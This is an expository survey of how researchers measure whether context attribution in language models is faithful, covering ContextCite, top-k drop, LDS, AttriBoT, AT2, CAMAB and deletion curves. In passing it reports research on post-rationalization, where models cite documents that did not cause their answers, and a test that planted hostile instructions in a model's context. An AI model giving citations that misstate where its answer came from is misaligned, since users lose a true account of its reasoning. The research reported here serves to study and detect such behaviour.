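# How the faithfulness of context attribution in language models is measured

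## What context attribution is and what it means for it to be faithful

Context attribution is the task of scoring each part of a language model's prompt by how much it contributed to what the model wrote. The scored parts, called sources, can be tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), sentences or whole passages. An attribution is faithful if its scores match what the model relied on, rather than what looks reasonable to a person. Researchers have no record of what the model relied on, so they test faithfulness indirectly, mostly by altering the prompt and observing the output.

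Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, named context attribution and gave it its usual definition. They meant it for practical uses such as checking generated statements and cutting irrelevant text from long prompts. They also planted hostile instructions in the context, and their method gave the planted source the highest score more than 95% of the time.

A short word problem makes the ideas concrete. Sentence 1: "Mara has 12 marbles." Sentence 2: "The shop opens at 9." Sentence 3: "Her brother gives her 7 more." The question is how many marbles Mara has. Sentence 2 is a distractor, and the right answer is 19. (The probabilities given for this problem are illustrative, not measurements.)

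### Generation, log-probability and the definition

An autoregressive language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything generated so far. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Walker and Ewetz (2025), who introduced the CAGE method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that each step is an ordinary classification, with the vocabulary as the set of classes and an input that grows by one token each time. This is why attribution methods designed for classifiers can be applied to language models.

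The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. For a response of several hundred tokens the product becomes tiny, so researchers work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token response, the sum is −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.69 = −1.02. A fall of 0.69 in log-probability means the response has become half as probable, and a fall of 2.3 means it has become a tenth as probable.

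Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a context attribution method as a function that takes a model, a query, a response and a context divided into *d* sources, and returns a real number for each source. A user who cares about a single statement in a long response can restrict the attribution to it. The relevant quantity is then the probability of the statement's tokens given the context, the query and the preceding part of the response. Walker and Ewetz use nearly the same definition, except that they score the entire prompt, including the query, rather than only the context.

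### Supporting a statement, causing it, and convincing a reader

The definition doesn't specify whether a high score means that a source supports a statement or that it influenced the model to produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, noticed that two research communities were using "attribution" for these two things. They named the first corroborative attribution, which is what a citation provides, and the second contributive attribution. They had training documents in mind for the contributive kind. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the prompt, and they use "context attribution" to mean the contributive kind.

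Corroborative and contributive attribution differ most visibly when the model is wrong. Suppose it answers that Mara has 21 marbles because it added the 9 from the shop's opening hour to her 12. Nothing in the prompt supports 21, so a corroborative method has nothing to return, but a good contributive method gives the opening hour a high score, which is what someone debugging the answer needs to see.

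A citation can also be correct but unfaithful when the model's answer is right. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have learned the answer in training and attached the document afterwards, which they call post-rationalization. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

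Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer from retrieved documents, for post-rationalization. They copied a short phrase from a cited statement in the model's answer into another document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had previously rated that document relevant but not cited it, and in 12% of cases when the document was random. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and subtracted the rate at which it would have cited the same document without the added words. They found rates of 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on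 Ledger. After they pasted four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable because the models and scoring rules differ. A citation that moves also does not prove where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion leaves the model's internal process unchanged. The test does show that a model's own citations can depend on surface wording, which makes them poor evidence that the cited text contributed to the answer.

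*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes the contribution of a source's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries. If the model also learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it may not change the output. A score near zero then correctly reflects the text's contribution but is misleading as a measure of how much the knowledge contributed.

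An explanation can convince a reader without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this convincingness plausibility and argue that confusing it with faithfulness is dangerous. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that looks sensible but has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. In the marble problem, a heat map that highlights sentences 1 and 3 is plausible to a reader who can do the addition, but it is unfaithful if the model answered 21.

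Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules for testing from this. People should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Tests also should not use human-made labels of the correct evidence, because these labels record what the model should have used. Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, that does not prove it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. The rule about labels is more contentious for context attribution, because a word problem with a planted distractor provides a kind of ground truth that is tempting to use.

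### Fixed-response scoring

After deleting sentence 1, a researcher can have the model answer again and compare the two answers. The comparison is difficult because the new answer may use different words even where its content is the same. Khan and Bhuyan had to match old and new sentences by word overlap, and Wallat and colleagues recovered the original statement in only 63–70% of their new answers.

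Most work on context attribution avoids the problem with fixed-response scoring. The researcher alters the prompt, keeps the original response as it was, and reads off how probable the model now finds it. The model generates nothing. Removing, masking or replacing sources in this way is called ablation. If the model's original response was simply "19", the results might look like this:

| Prompt | Probability of "19" | Fall in log-probability |
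|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.90 | – |
| Without sentence 1 (12 marbles) | 0.03 | 3.40 |
| Without sentence 2 (the shop) | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without sentence 3 (7 more) | 0.06 | 2.71 |

Fixed-response scoring detects changes too small to alter the generated text, such as the fall from 0.90 to 0.88, but it does not show what the model would have generated instead. Without sentence 1, the model might have answered "7" or said that the problem lacks a number, and the score would be the same in both cases. Trinh and colleagues raise the related objection that a response's likelihood does not measure whether the model can still get the answer right.

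### Two standards of faithfulness

"What the model relied on" can mean two different things. Scores are faithful by a behavioural standard if they predict how the output changes when someone alters the sources, and by an internal standard if they describe the computation inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, draws the corresponding distinction between studying a model through input-output pairs and studying its activations and parameters.

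*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns the explanations that models write of their own answers, uses a behavioural standard in which a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a formal version with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the change in output implied by the scores to lie within a tolerance ξ of the actual change, for every alteration of the input in a stated family. The second, validity, requires the altered inputs to be of a kind that appeared in the model's training, because otherwise the measured change may only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar text.

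Whether attribution scores count as faithful depends heavily on both the family of alterations and the tolerance. If the falls in the table above are the scores, they exactly match the effect of removing any single sentence, because they are measurements of that effect. For removing sentences 1 and 3 together, adding the scores predicts a fall of 3.40 + 2.71 = 6.11. But the model was already unlikely to say "19" with one number missing, and with both missing the probability might only sink to 0.02, a fall of 3.81, which is 2.30 less than predicted.

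Jacovi and Goldberg call the idea that sources contribute independently the linearity assumption, and note that it has been justly criticized. It can still be useful in practice, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that simple additive models of a response's probability, computed on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 1, were often quite accurate. This partial success is also a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. They expect every explanation method to have a counterexample, so calling a method "not faithful" conveys little information.

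The internal standard is harder to meet. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same final predictions as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its causal structure also matches the model's. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the stronger condition layer by layer, so that the explanation's intermediate values should closely match the network's activations. They also say that methods for explaining a trained model from outside are typically meant to achieve only behavioural faithfulness.

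A plain context attribution cannot satisfy a strict reading of the layer-by-layer condition, because three scores for three sentences contain no intermediate steps to compare with the network's. Suppose one network adds 12 and 7, while another has memorised an answer for prompts that contain both numbers. If the two responded identically to every deletion, they would deserve the same scores on the behavioural standard, so the scores would not distinguish them.

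Whether this matters depends on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the literature, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, behavioural tests would also settle questions about a model's internal reasoning. Madsen and colleagues give reason to doubt it, since models with indistinguishable accuracy can have different internal mechanisms and yield contradictory attributions for the same input. This does not refute the assumption, because equally accurate models can still behave differently on some inputs. But no finite test can establish that two models behave the same on every input.

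Almost all the metrics in use test the behavioural standard. The top-k drop measures how far the response's log-probability falls when the highest-scored sources are removed, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) checks whether the scores rank random ablations correctly. Papers that use such tests sometimes describe them as measuring more than behaviour. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) defines faithfulness as how accurately a method explains a model's inner workings, but it ranks methods by how few words a second model has to rewrite before the first one changes its prediction, which is a behavioural measurement. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes its perturbation tests more modestly, as an estimate of behavioural influence. *What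 Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns written self-explanations, argues that a model could pass the existing behavioural tests even if the supposed cause never entered the computation that produces the explanation.

CAGE belongs on the behavioural side, because Walker and Ewetz describe it as a "structured abstraction" for tracing influence and not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. It builds an attribution graph whose edges represent the influence of earlier tokens on later ones. Their evidence for it is deletion tests and comparisons with sentences known to be relevant.

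### Base methods

A base method explains one generated token or sentence by scoring everything that came before it. The simplest is leave-one-out perturbation, which removes or replaces one source at a time and records how far the log-probability of the explained text falls. The table above shows scores of this kind. The method runs the model once for every source, which takes a lot of compute for long prompts.

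Two related methods each change one part of this procedure. Context length probing, as Walker and Ewetz implement it, makes the same replacements but measures how much the probability distribution over the whole vocabulary shifts, not just the probability of the token the model wrote. ReAGent fills the gap with words that another language model predicts for that position, so that the altered prompt still reads like normal text.

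Integrated gradients scores tokens using gradients instead of deleting them. A gradient measures how much the output would change for a very small change in a token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. When the model is already confident about an input, gradients near that input can shrink almost to zero even for important tokens. The method therefore moves in steps from an uninformative baseline to the real embedding, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two embeddings. The baseline and the number of steps vary between papers. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use five steps from a vector of zeros, and Walker and Ewetz use twenty from the embedding of the end-of-sequence token.

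At each layer of a transformer, attention weights determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. Summing or averaging these weights over the whole network gives a score for every source and takes little computation. AttnLRP passes the model's output value for a token backwards through the layers, dividing it among the inputs of each operation by rules designed for attention. Information flow routes represents the network's computation as a graph of token representations at successive layers, estimates how much each connection adds to the representation it feeds, and follows the important connections back from the prediction. In a CAGE graph, the nodes are pieces of text instead of internal representations.

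Reading attention weights or activations does not guarantee that a method is faithful in the internal sense. The weights are part of the computation, but their sum doesn't necessarily measure how much the model relies on each part of the context. In experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attention scores performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any claim that a method is inherently interpretable as unproven until someone has tested it.

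### Row attribution

A base method explains only one of the many steps in a response. The usual way to extend it to the whole response is what Walker and Ewetz call row attribution. This method applies the base method to each token or sentence to be explained and writes the scores in a row of a table. It then discards the scores on generated text and adds the rows together, which leaves a total score for each part of the prompt.

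Suppose the model shows its working and writes: "Mara starts with 12 and gets 7. That makes 19." Leave-one-out perturbation under fixed-response scoring might give this table:

| Explained sentence | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | First generated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara starts with 12 and gets 7." | 4.00 | 0.10 | 3.50 | – |
| "That makes 19." | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 3.20 |

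For the whole response, row attribution adds the two rows and returns 4.03, 0.10 and 3.52, which looks sensible. For the final sentence alone, it returns 0.03, 0.00 and 0.02. These small scores are accurate about direct effects. With the working still in place, the model can read 12 and 7 from its own text, so deleting sentence 1 hardly makes "19" less probable. But the scores leave out sentence 1's indirect effect, so the answer appears almost independent of the prompt even though the working contains a 12 only because sentence 1 did.

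The 3.20 in the last column records this dependence. Row attribution discards it after the base method has run, so changing the base method does not help. ContextCite fits a simple additive model to the results of many random ablations, so it is not a row attribution, but it has the same problem when it explains a late statement because it also holds the earlier part of the response fixed. An attribution graph keeps the column that row attribution discards and uses it to pass influence from the answer back through the working to the prompt.

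## Removing context and measuring the response's log-probability

If an attribution is faithful by the behavioural standard, removing the sources it scores highly should make the original response much less probable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built two metrics on this idea, the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which both use fixed-response scoring.

### Top-k drop

The top-k drop compares the log-probability of the response R before and after removing the k highest-scored sources from the context C, with the query Q unchanged.

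top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without its top k sources, Q)

Suppose an attribution method scores a context's four sources 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the response has a log-probability of −2 given the full context. Removing source 1 lowers the log-probability to −5, so the top-1 drop is −2 − (−5) = 3, which means the response has become about 20 times less probable. If removing sources 1 and 2 lowers the log-probability to −6.5, the top-2 drop is 4.5.

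A larger drop means the method found sources that matter more to this response. The drop is only useful for comparing methods on the same responses, because a long response has more log-probability to lose than a short one. Some researchers correct for length. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) divides the log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, so its drops are mostly below 1, while drops that aren't divided by length can exceed 100.

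The metric uses only the attribution's ranking of the sources. Scores of 300, 1, 0.5 and 0 would give the same drop at every k as scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, because both sets rank the sources in the same order. Papers usually report the drop at k = 1, 3 and 5. A deletion curve extends the measurement to the whole ranking.

### The linear datamodeling score

LDS tests whether the scores predict the effects of many different removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took it from research on training data, where the sources are training examples. The researcher draws random ablations, each described by a list v with a 1 for every source kept and a 0 for every source removed. The attribution's prediction for an ablation is the sum of the scores of the kept sources:

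prediction(v) = score₁·v₁ + score₂·v₂ + … + score_d·v_d

LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities of the response. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Log-probabilities give the same result, since taking a logarithm does not change the order.

With the four sources above, four ablations might give these results:

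| Sources kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Predicted rank | Measured log-probability | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.0 | 1 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 2 | −2.3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 3 | −5.0 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 4 | −6.5 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one in the first two rows and agree in the others, so the squared differences add up to 2. The formula for m ablations without ties is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Source 2's score is twice source 3's, but source 3 helps slightly more when source 1 is also in the context. The top-1 drop cannot detect this error.

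Multiplying every score by ten leaves LDS unchanged, so even a perfect LDS does not mean that a score of 3 corresponds to a fall of 3. LDS and the top-1 drop also remove different amounts of context. The top-1 drop removes a single source, while the random ablation usually used for LDS removes each source with probability one half. For a context of 42 sentences, the average in the HotpotQA question set, this removes about 21 sentences at once.

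### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The top-k drop measures whether the highest-scored sources are necessary. A complementary test keeps only those sources and measures whether they are enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score each input feature, credits DeYoung and colleagues with naming the two tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. A faithful attribution should have a large comprehensiveness drop and a small sufficiency drop.

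If the prediction is the response's log-probability, comprehensiveness equals the top-k drop, which is 4.5 in the example for k = 2. Keeping only sources 1 and 2 gives −2.5, so the sufficiency drop is −2 − (−2.5) = 0.5. The two measures can diverge. If an answer needs five sentences, removing any one of them lowers its log-probability, but no single sentence is sufficient. If two sentences each state the answer, either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

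In August 2026, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness for models that return only text. The model answers once from the selected sentences alone and once from the rest of the prompt. A scoring function then rates, from 0 to 1, how well each new answer retains the target sentence from the original response. Generative sufficiency is the first answer's score, and generative comprehensiveness is the second's. Low comprehensiveness is therefore good, the reverse of the original convention. The faithfulness gap is the difference between the two scores.

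The paper's preferred scoring function is an entailment model, which judges whether the new answer implies the target sentence. For comparison, it also uses fixed-response scoring, with the log-likelihood rescaled so that an empty prompt gives 0 and the full prompt gives 1. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote short biographies from lists of facts:

| How the sentences were selected | Sufficiency (entailment) | Comprehensiveness (entailment) | Gap (entailment) | Gap (log-likelihood) |
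|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's trained interpreter | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted to text-only access | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between prompt and output | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| Random | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.180 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the effects of random removals. Word matching does not query the model, yet it has by far the largest gap under log-likelihood and the smallest positive gap under entailment. This is probably because log-likelihood is higher when the exact wording of the target sentence is kept, whereas a paraphrase is enough for entailment. Comprehensiveness also stays high throughout, which the paper attributes to the model's ability to write plausible text from memory.

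A more basic weakness of the gap is that selecting the entire prompt gives a perfect result, with a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0 under the rescaled log-likelihood, even though that explanation is uninformative. The experiment keeps every sentence with a positive score, so methods can differ in how much they select. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises the related concern that such tests may be unfair to methods whose scores remove different amounts of information. The top-k drop at least removes the same number of sources for every method.

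### How methods estimate the effects of removal

Several attribution methods are designed to predict the effects that these metrics measure. The methods differ mainly in how many times they run the model.

ContextCite uses regression. It draws random ablations, keeping each source with probability one half, and records the probability p of the original response under each. It then converts p to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because a straight-line model could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Finally, it fits one weight per source, and these weights are the attribution scores. The fit minimises

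Σ (measured logit − intercept − Σ weightᵢ·vᵢ)² + λ·Σ |weightᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the ablations. The second term, which gives the LASSO method its name, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

This penalty reduces the number of ablations the method needs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a generated statement usually depends on only a few sources, counting a source as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In theory, the number of ablations needed then grows linearly with the number of relevant sources but only logarithmically with the total number of sources. In one of their examples, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would need 99 runs of the model, including one on the full context.

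The 2024 evaluation of ContextCite used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about a whole Wikipedia article, HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, and CNN/DailyMail has news articles to summarise. Each sentence of a response was scored separately, and the scores were averaged. With 32 ablations, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on the top-k drop and LDS, and more ablations could improve its results.

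*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to approximate leave-one-out with less computation. When two prompts begin with the same text, the model can reuse its stored calculations for that part, which saves about half the computation in theory and made the method about 1.6 times faster in practice. A hierarchical search removes whole paragraphs first, then examines individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects. A smaller model from the same family can also replace the large one. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and the correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

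The combined shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times faster. However, the small model's scores measure its own sensitivity to each source, so they are evidence about the large model only to the extent that the two models agree. Liu and colleagues judged every method by how well it recovered the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. AttriBoT had the best trade-off between accuracy and speed on this measure, but the measure also lowers ContextCite's score wherever its results differ from leave-one-out.

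AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, moves most of the cost to a training stage. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the fact that a transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights, and that some heads are more informative than others. They learn one coefficient θ for each head and score a source by a weighted sum:

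scoreᵢ = Σ θ_head · (attention that the head pays to source i)

AT2 learns its coefficients from 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. The training maximises the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of the ablations. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 performed about as well as regressions fitted to each example with a substantial number of ablations, even though a plain average of the attention weights gave poor attributions on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

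CAMAB, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses the results of earlier ablations to choose later ones. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying new slot machines and using the ones that have paid out. CAMAB maintains a probability distribution over the weight of each source. In each round it draws weights from that distribution, keeps the sources whose weights are positive, measures the response's average log-probability per token, and updates the distribution. Each source's final average weight is its score.

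With 40 runs of Llama-3.1-8B per example on HotpotQA, CAMAB's top-1 drop was 0.521 per token, compared with 0.475 for SHAP, which estimates each source's average contribution across many subsets, 0.429 for ContextCite, and 0.024 for random scores. CAMAB's advantage over SHAP depends on the number of runs. With 20 runs, CAMAB's drop was 0.501 and SHAP's was 0.265. With 100 runs, their top-1 drops were almost equal, and SHAP had the larger top-5 drop, at 0.747 compared with 0.730. On CNN/DailyMail, the two methods were close even with 40 runs, except on the top-5 drop.

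Pan and colleagues found that SHAP outperformed ContextCite, but the 2024 ContextCite paper found that ContextCite outperformed a version of SHAP, especially with few ablations. The difference in set-up may explain the conflict, because Pan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their own machine with a different regression target and ran the other methods through commercial interfaces.

### The July 2026 comparison

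In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on three models, using the top-k drop and LDS. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most promising pieces. It scores each piece by either twice the effect of removing it from the full context or the effect of adding it to an empty one, whichever is larger. TokenShapley instead compares the model's internal vectors for the response with those for the context.

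The main results for ContextCite and AttriBoT were:

| Model | Dataset | Top-1 drop, ContextCite | Top-1 drop, AttriBoT | LDS, ContextCite | LDS, AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TyDi QA | 64.23 | 38.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 41.66 | 23.29 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | CNN/DailyMail | 52.79 | 52.48 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | TyDi QA | 61.66 | 99.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
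| Qwen 3 8B | HotpotQA | 45.20 | 92.24 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | CNN/DailyMail | 51.86 | 104.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3 32B | TyDi QA | 40.89 | 41.05 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 32B | HotpotQA | 26.51 | 27.02 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 32B | CNN/DailyMail | 55.90 | 64.02 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

TracLLM's LDS ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 in these nine settings, and TokenShapley's from 0.11 to 0.56. The appendix adds two question-answering sets built from search queries, MS MARCO and Natural Questions. With five datasets and three models, there are 15 settings in total, and ContextCite had the highest LDS in all of them. AttriBoT had the highest top-1 drop in 12 settings, and ContextCite had it in the other three, the Llama rows of the table.

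Those three rows are odd. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call leave-one-out an oracle for the top-1 drop because it measures the effect of every single removal and picks the largest, so no method can beat it on the same response with the same kind of removal. ContextCite's lead of 64.23 to 38.94 therefore implies that the AttriBoT scores in this experiment were not exact leave-one-out scores, and that in at least some prompts they missed the sentence whose removal causes the largest drop. On Qwen 3 8B, AttriBoT's top-1 drop is 1.6 to 2 times ContextCite's in the table but at most about 5% higher on MS MARCO and NQ. These inconsistencies may reflect the implementation as much as the methods.

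On MS MARCO and NQ, removing AttriBoT's top source (k = 1) always caused the largest drop in log-probability, but ContextCite led or tied when the top three or five sources were removed. The sources that cause the largest drops when removed individually may not cause the largest drop when removed together. ContextCite may have an advantage at larger k because its regression is fitted to examples with many sources removed at once.

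### The circularity objection

Trinh and colleagues argue that results like these are partly built into the metrics. The top-1 drop measures the same thing as a leave-one-out score, the fall in log-probability after one removal. ContextCite fits its weights to predict the effects of random ablations, which is also what LDS tests. AT2's training objective is even closer to LDS, since it maximises an ordinary correlation where LDS uses a rank correlation. Methods with other aims are therefore at a disadvantage on these metrics.

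Other metrics have this problem too. Some evaluations check completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass this check trivially. The August 2026 paper on black-box attribution calls token-level metrics "circular evaluation" and uses entailment to compare its interpreter with methods that have access to the model's internals.

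The natural reply is that behavioural faithfulness means predicting the effects of removal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry define a set of tokens as influencing a model if removing them would substantially change what it generates. On that definition, it is reasonable to design a method to do well on the metric, much as it is fair to judge a weather model fitted to past temperatures on future ones.

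The reply works well for LDS. A context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible subsets, so a fresh random sample will almost certainly contain none of the 32 that ContextCite used for fitting. Its weights can therefore predict the new subsets only if they capture something general about how the model responds to that context. The test is harder for AT2, because its coefficients come from other prompts.

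This reply works less well for exact leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because the method has already made the measurement that the metric repeats. A high top-1 drop for AttriBoT shows that its shortcuts preserve the leave-one-out ranking, but it is not independent support for leave-one-out. The reply also doesn't make LDS a neutral way to compare methods, because random removal of half the context is only one family of alterations, and ContextCite is the method that trains on it.

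Changing the measurement gives some idea of how much circularity matters. Pan and colleagues also removed the top-scored sources, let the model answer again, and measured how similar in meaning the new and old answers were. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B and 40 runs, CAMAB changed the answers most, followed by SHAP and ContextCite, the same order as for the top-k drop. In the August 2026 experiment with entailment on Llama-3.1-8B, a version of LIME that fits a linear model to log-likelihoods had a faithfulness gap of 0.149 and sentence-level leave-one-out had 0.123, against 0.108 for the paper's own interpreter. So methods based on likelihood did well on tests that did not use it. Word matching gained most from a switch to log-likelihood, and circularity cannot explain that gain because word matching is not fitted to log-likelihood.

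These checks still remove text, so they share any distortion that removal introduces. Trinh and colleagues' alternative adds knowledge to the model's weights and measures the accuracy of the model's answers instead of likelihood. It ranks the methods differently.

### When sources interact

LDS predicts the effect of a group of sources by adding their scores, so it assumes linearity, meaning that sources contribute independently. This assumption fails in extreme cases, such as when the response needs both of two sources, or when either one is enough because they repeat the same fact.

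| Sources kept | Log-probability if both are needed | Log-probability if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1 | −1 |
| A only | −5 | −1 |
| B only | −5 | −1 |
| Neither | −5 | −5 |

In the first case, leave-one-out gives A and B scores of 4 each, which add up to 8, although removing both lowers the log-probability by only 4. In the second case, it gives both a score of 0. An additive model fitted by least squares to all four rows avoids these extremes, but it gives A and B scores of 2 each in both cases, so its scores don't distinguish two quite different kinds of behaviour.

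This failure lowers LDS only modestly. Over the four rows, with tied values sharing their average rank, the fitted scores have an LDS of about 0.82 in either case. Their predicted log-probabilities are off by 1 in every row, but are still correctly highest with both sources and lowest with neither. A method can therefore reach an LDS in the low 0.80s, as several entries in the July 2026 comparison do, even when there are strong interactions.

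Attribution is harder when one source changes the meaning of another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. With all three sentences present, the last one supports a statement that Charlie visits San Francisco. Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John and the last sentence counts against the statement, so no single score for the last sentence can be right in both prompts.

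Such dependencies should be more common between words than between sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with individual words as sources on DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a paragraph. It still matched or outperformed the other methods, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. They suggest this may be because a statement depends on many individual words, so that few weights are really zero, or because the stronger dependencies between words make a linear model less accurate. More ablations could fix only the first problem. The sentence-level results also come from other datasets, so some of the difference may be due to the questions in DROP.

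Pan and colleagues say that CAMAB captures interactions implicitly, through a matrix that records which sources it has kept together. In one HotpotQA example, the strongest correlations derived from this matrix were between sentences on the same subtopic. But the measured log-probabilities affect the matrix only by influencing which subsets CAMAB tries next, so the correlations are at best indirect evidence of interaction. CAMAB still returns only one score per source.

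Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out a few ablations for each prompt and computing an LDS on them before trusting ContextCite's scores. LDS can stay above 0.8 when two sources interact completely, so it would be safer to check the size of the prediction errors on those ablations as well as the ranking of the predictions.

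## Deletion curves: the RISE and MAS scores

A deletion test covers the whole ranking, while the top-k drop tests only the k highest-scored sources. It masks sources one at a time, from highest-scored to lowest, until the whole prompt is masked. After each step, the researcher measures the model's probability of producing the original response. These measurements form a curve, and the area under it is the score.

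Work on language models commonly uses two scores of this kind, and lower is better for both. The RISE deletion score is the area under the deletion curve. MAS, short for magnitude aligned scoring, adds a penalty when the sizes of the attribution scores do not match the sizes of the effects.

### The procedure

A sentence-level deletion test has six steps:

1. Rank the prompt's sentences by attribution score, highest first.
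2. Compute the probability of the original response given the full prompt.
3. Replace every token of the top sentence with an end-of-sequence token, the marker that normally ends a text, and compute the probability of the same response again.
4. Replace the next sentence too, keep the earlier ones masked, and continue until the whole prompt is masked.
5. Rescale the measurements so that the full prompt gives 1 and the fully masked prompt gives 0.
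6. Plot them against the fraction of the prompt masked, and take the area under the curve.

If p is the measurement at a given step, the rescaled response is (p − p_masked) / (p_full − p_masked). Walker and Ewetz evaluate CAGE using sentence-level deletion with end-of-sequence tokens, but they do not specify how they normalise the curve.

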